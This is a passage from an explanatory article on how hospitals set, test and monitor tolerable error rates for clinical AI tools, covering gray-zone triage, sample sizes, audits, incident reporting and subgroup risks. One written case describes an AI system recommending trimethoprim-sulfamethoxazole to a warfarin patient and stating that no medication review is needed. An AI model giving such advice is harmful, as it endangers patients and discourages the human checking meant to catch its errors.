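The calculation is useful even when the estimates are uncertain. A hospital that skips it still tolerates some number of injuries, but doesn't know how many. If the tool makes errors in 0.1% of summaries, it meets the limit under every combination of estimates, and if it makes errors in 30%, it fails under all of them. Between those rates, the hospital needs better estimates before it relies on the answer.

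Because the terms multiply, doubling any one of them halves p_max. The estimate to test first is therefore the one with the widest range relative to its size. If s is between 8% and 12% but g could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, p_max depends mostly on g, falling from 12.5% to 1.25% as g rises from 1% to 10%. The hospital would learn more by following up patients whose summaries contained a missed error than by having another panel rate how serious the errors were.

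When a study finds no injuries, it is safer to set g to the upper end of the range that fits the data, which was about 4% for the harmful advice at the Penda clinics. Finding no injuries doesn't mean that g is zero, and putting g = 0 into the formula would allow any error rate.

### Deciding output by output

A single error rate averages over all of a system's outputs, but many AI systems are more reliable on some cases than on others. If a system gives a score for each case, a hospital can use the scores to decide which cases a person must review.

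*Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SA-ROC for setting a tolerable error rate. Doctors set two targets, for instance that at least 95% of the patients the tool rules in have the disease and at least 99% of those it rules out don't. Software then uses past cases to find two cut-off scores that meet these targets. The tool can act without review on patients who score above the upper cut-off or below the lower one. The rest fall into a "gray zone", where a person must decide. Stricter targets make the gray zone larger.

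Kim and colleagues compared two mammography tools, both cleared by the US regulator, on 1,000 past cases. The first was better overall at distinguishing cancers from healthy cases. But when the rule-out zone could contain no cancers, the second tool cleared 290 women and the first only 167. A hospital that wants to automate the safest cases needs to know how a tool performs at the extremes of its scores, because overall accuracy may not show this.

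The 1,000 cases are a small sample for such a strict target. About 400 of them had cancer, and a cut-off that misses none of those could still miss up to about 0.7% of future cancers. The targets also depend on how common the disease is. Suppose an upper cut-off catches half of all cancers and wrongly flags 1% of healthy women. Where 40% of women have cancer, as in this sample, 97% of those flagged have it. In a screening programme where 0.6% have cancer, only about 23% of those flagged do. Hospitals therefore have to set the cut-offs with data from their own patients.

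Human review would not necessarily have made the rule-out zone safer. Radiologists were least accurate on the cases the tools rated most likely to be healthy, because they flagged many of these women as suspicious. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) finds that such tools can improve radiologists' performance even when the AI is no better than the radiologists overall. But the tools may reduce work only modestly. According to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, tools that report normal chest X-rays on their own can detect more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but correctly clear only 28% to 67% of normal ones.

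Diagnosis involves more than one yes-or-no answer, but a similar approach can work. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system that chooses tests and diagnoses from lists and gives each option a probability, instead of writing text. In a replay of the records of 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases, the system was right 86.5% of the time on average. In one run, it kept the 269 cases (49.3%) in which it was most confident and referred the rest to a clinician. It was right in 265 of the cases it kept, or 98.5% (95% confidence interval 96.2% to 99.4%).

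The system made 71 errors in that run and sent 67 of them for review. Whether patients benefit depends on what the reviewers then do. If they miss 40% of those 67, about 31 errors get through, including the four that nobody reviewed. If they reviewed all 546 cases with the same miss rate, about 28 would get through. The system would therefore halve the reviewing but let through about three more errors. If the reviewers used the extra time to reduce their miss rate to 30%, the total would fall from 31 to about 24.

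The 98.5% average also depends on the mix of patients. Appendicitis made up 130 of the 269 kept cases, and the system diagnosed all of them correctly. In the other 139, it was right 97.1% of the time. Across all cases, kept or not, its accuracy was 99.9% for appendicitis but only 45.7% for pneumonia. A hospital with fewer appendicitis patients should expect the system to keep fewer cases, get a larger share of them wrong, or both.

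AI-written documents are harder to sort this way because a discharge summary has dozens of statements and no single score. A hospital can instead sort the statements by content, so that a pharmacist checks every drug and dose while the doctor only skims the description of the ward stay. The statements with the highest s and g then get the most careful review.

### How many cases prove a low error rate

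A hospital that has calculated p_max still has to show that the tool's error rate is below it. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this falls to 5% after about 3,000 cases. Testers who find no errors in 3,000 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, 95% confidence requires about 3/p_max cases with no errors.

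One error in the sample raises the number of cases needed to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. Testers should set the sample size and the number of errors allowed before they start, because the confidence level no longer holds if they keep adding cases until the result looks good.

A good tool can easily fail the strictest version of the test, which allows no errors in 3,000 cases. A tool with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. To avoid rejecting such tools, a hospital needs to use a larger sample and allow a few errors.

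The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every error. If they miss 40% of errors, 3,000 apparently error-free cases count as only 1,800, so they need 5,000 for the same assurance. The test cases must also resemble those the tool will be used on, and a software update can make the old results out of date.

The main practical advantage of splitting the path into steps is that the hospital can check the limit much sooner than by counting injuries. To show that injuries occur in fewer than five of every 100,000 summaries, it would need 60,000 summaries without an injury. To show that the error rate is below 2.5%, it needs only 120 summaries without an error, or a few hundred with a few errors. The disadvantage is that the conclusion about injuries then depends on the estimates for the other steps.

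### Monitoring after the tool is in use

Any of the terms can change. Doctors may become less careful as they get used to a tool, a vendor may replace the model, and N grows if more wards adopt the tool. A hospital can detect some of these changes by regularly checking a random sample of summaries. If it checks 400 a month and the error rate is 1%, it should find about four with an error. Investigating whenever it finds nine or more would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months, and would give it an almost 90% chance of detecting a rise to 2.5% within two months.

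Sampling is a poor way to find rare failures or learn why they happened, so hospitals also need to investigate individual cases. Mui and colleagues propose that reviewers first save the input, the output and the software version, since a vendor may update the tool before anyone can reproduce the mistake. The reviewers then record what exposed the weakness, how the AI failed, how the failure affected care and what the hospital will change. Each change needs a named owner and a deadline.

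In one written case, an AI system recommends the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for an older patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin, and adds that no further medication review is necessary. The combination can cause serious bleeding. The recommended changes include an automatic check for interactions with warfarin and a pharmacist's review. Reviewing a case like this can add an unforeseen branch to the fault tree, but it can't show how often the failure happens.

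Two clinicians classified five such cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. But both helped write the proposal, and the cases were written to illustrate it. Reviewers working from incomplete records of real events will probably agree less often.

A single hospital may see a particular failure only once. In August 2026, the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI opened its national reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Hospitals and clinicians can report errors confidentially and free of charge, whether or not the errors reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when it identifies a hazard.

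ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of whom were responsible for quality, safety or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision. These are shares of respondents, so they don't measure how many outputs were wrong.

Reports to the network have the same limitation. Ten reports about a tool could come from 10,000 outputs or ten million, and many errors go unreported. ECRI ranks failure to recognise and report harm fifth among its patient-safety concerns for 2026 (ECRI, *AI use in diagnostic care*, 2026). It attributes under-reporting partly to complicated reporting systems and staff who don't feel safe speaking up, according to TechTarget (2026). A hospital that fixes these problems may see more reports even as its error rate falls.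 Reports are therefore useful for identifying failures to look for, but the random sample gives a better estimate of p.

### Groups, consent and delay

A tool can meet its limit on average and still be unsafe for some patients. Suppose it makes errors in 1% of summaries for most patients, but in 20% for the one patient in twenty who speaks through an interpreter. The average is 1.95%, which is below the 2.5% limit. If the other rates are the same as in the discharge example, patients with an interpreter face a 1 in 2,500 risk of injury, compared with 1 in 50,000 for everyone else, and suffer about half of all the injuries.

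The remedy is to set a limit for each group as well as for the total. But showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 error-free cases in every group, and a single hospital may not have that many patients who need an interpreter. It can pool data with other hospitals, or have a person write these patients' summaries until it has enough data. The miss rate may also differ between groups, since a patient who can't read the summary is less likely to notice a mistake.

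The people at risk also rarely choose the limit. A hospital board that accepts five injuries a year saves staff time, while its patients suffer the injuries. Some patients can refuse an AI scribe, but an asylum claimant can't refuse a summary that the Home Office doesn't disclose. Institutions can at least publish the limit and the reasons for it, disclose their use of AI, and include patients or claimants' representatives in setting the limit. The less choice people have, the stronger the case for a strict limit and an easy way to correct mistakes.

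None of this means that the five people who get hurt have consented, but nobody asked the eight patients whom handwritten summaries injure each year either. However, a new tool may injure people who would have been safe before, even if it injures fewer overall. A hospital that counts only the total treats those injuries as fully offset by the ones the tool prevents, and a patient who would have been safe without it could reasonably object.

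Delaying a tool can also harm patients. If handwritten summaries injure eight patients a year and the tool would injure five, each year of further testing leads to three more injuries than adopting the tool would. But if doctors miss 80% of serious errors instead of 40%, the tool would injure ten. If the hospital thinks there is a 70% chance that the lower miss rate is right, the expected number of injuries with the tool is 6.5 a year. That is still fewer than eight, but there is a 30% chance that adopting the tool would increase injuries.

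The hospital could use the tool for a tenth of its summaries for a year, and audit what the doctors sign, before deciding whether to adopt it fully. At an error rate of 2.5%, those 10,000 summaries would contain about 25 serious errors. If the auditors found most of them, they could distinguish a 40% miss rate among the doctors from an 80% one. If the higher rate proved right, errors would have injured about one patient during the trial, compared with ten under full adoption.
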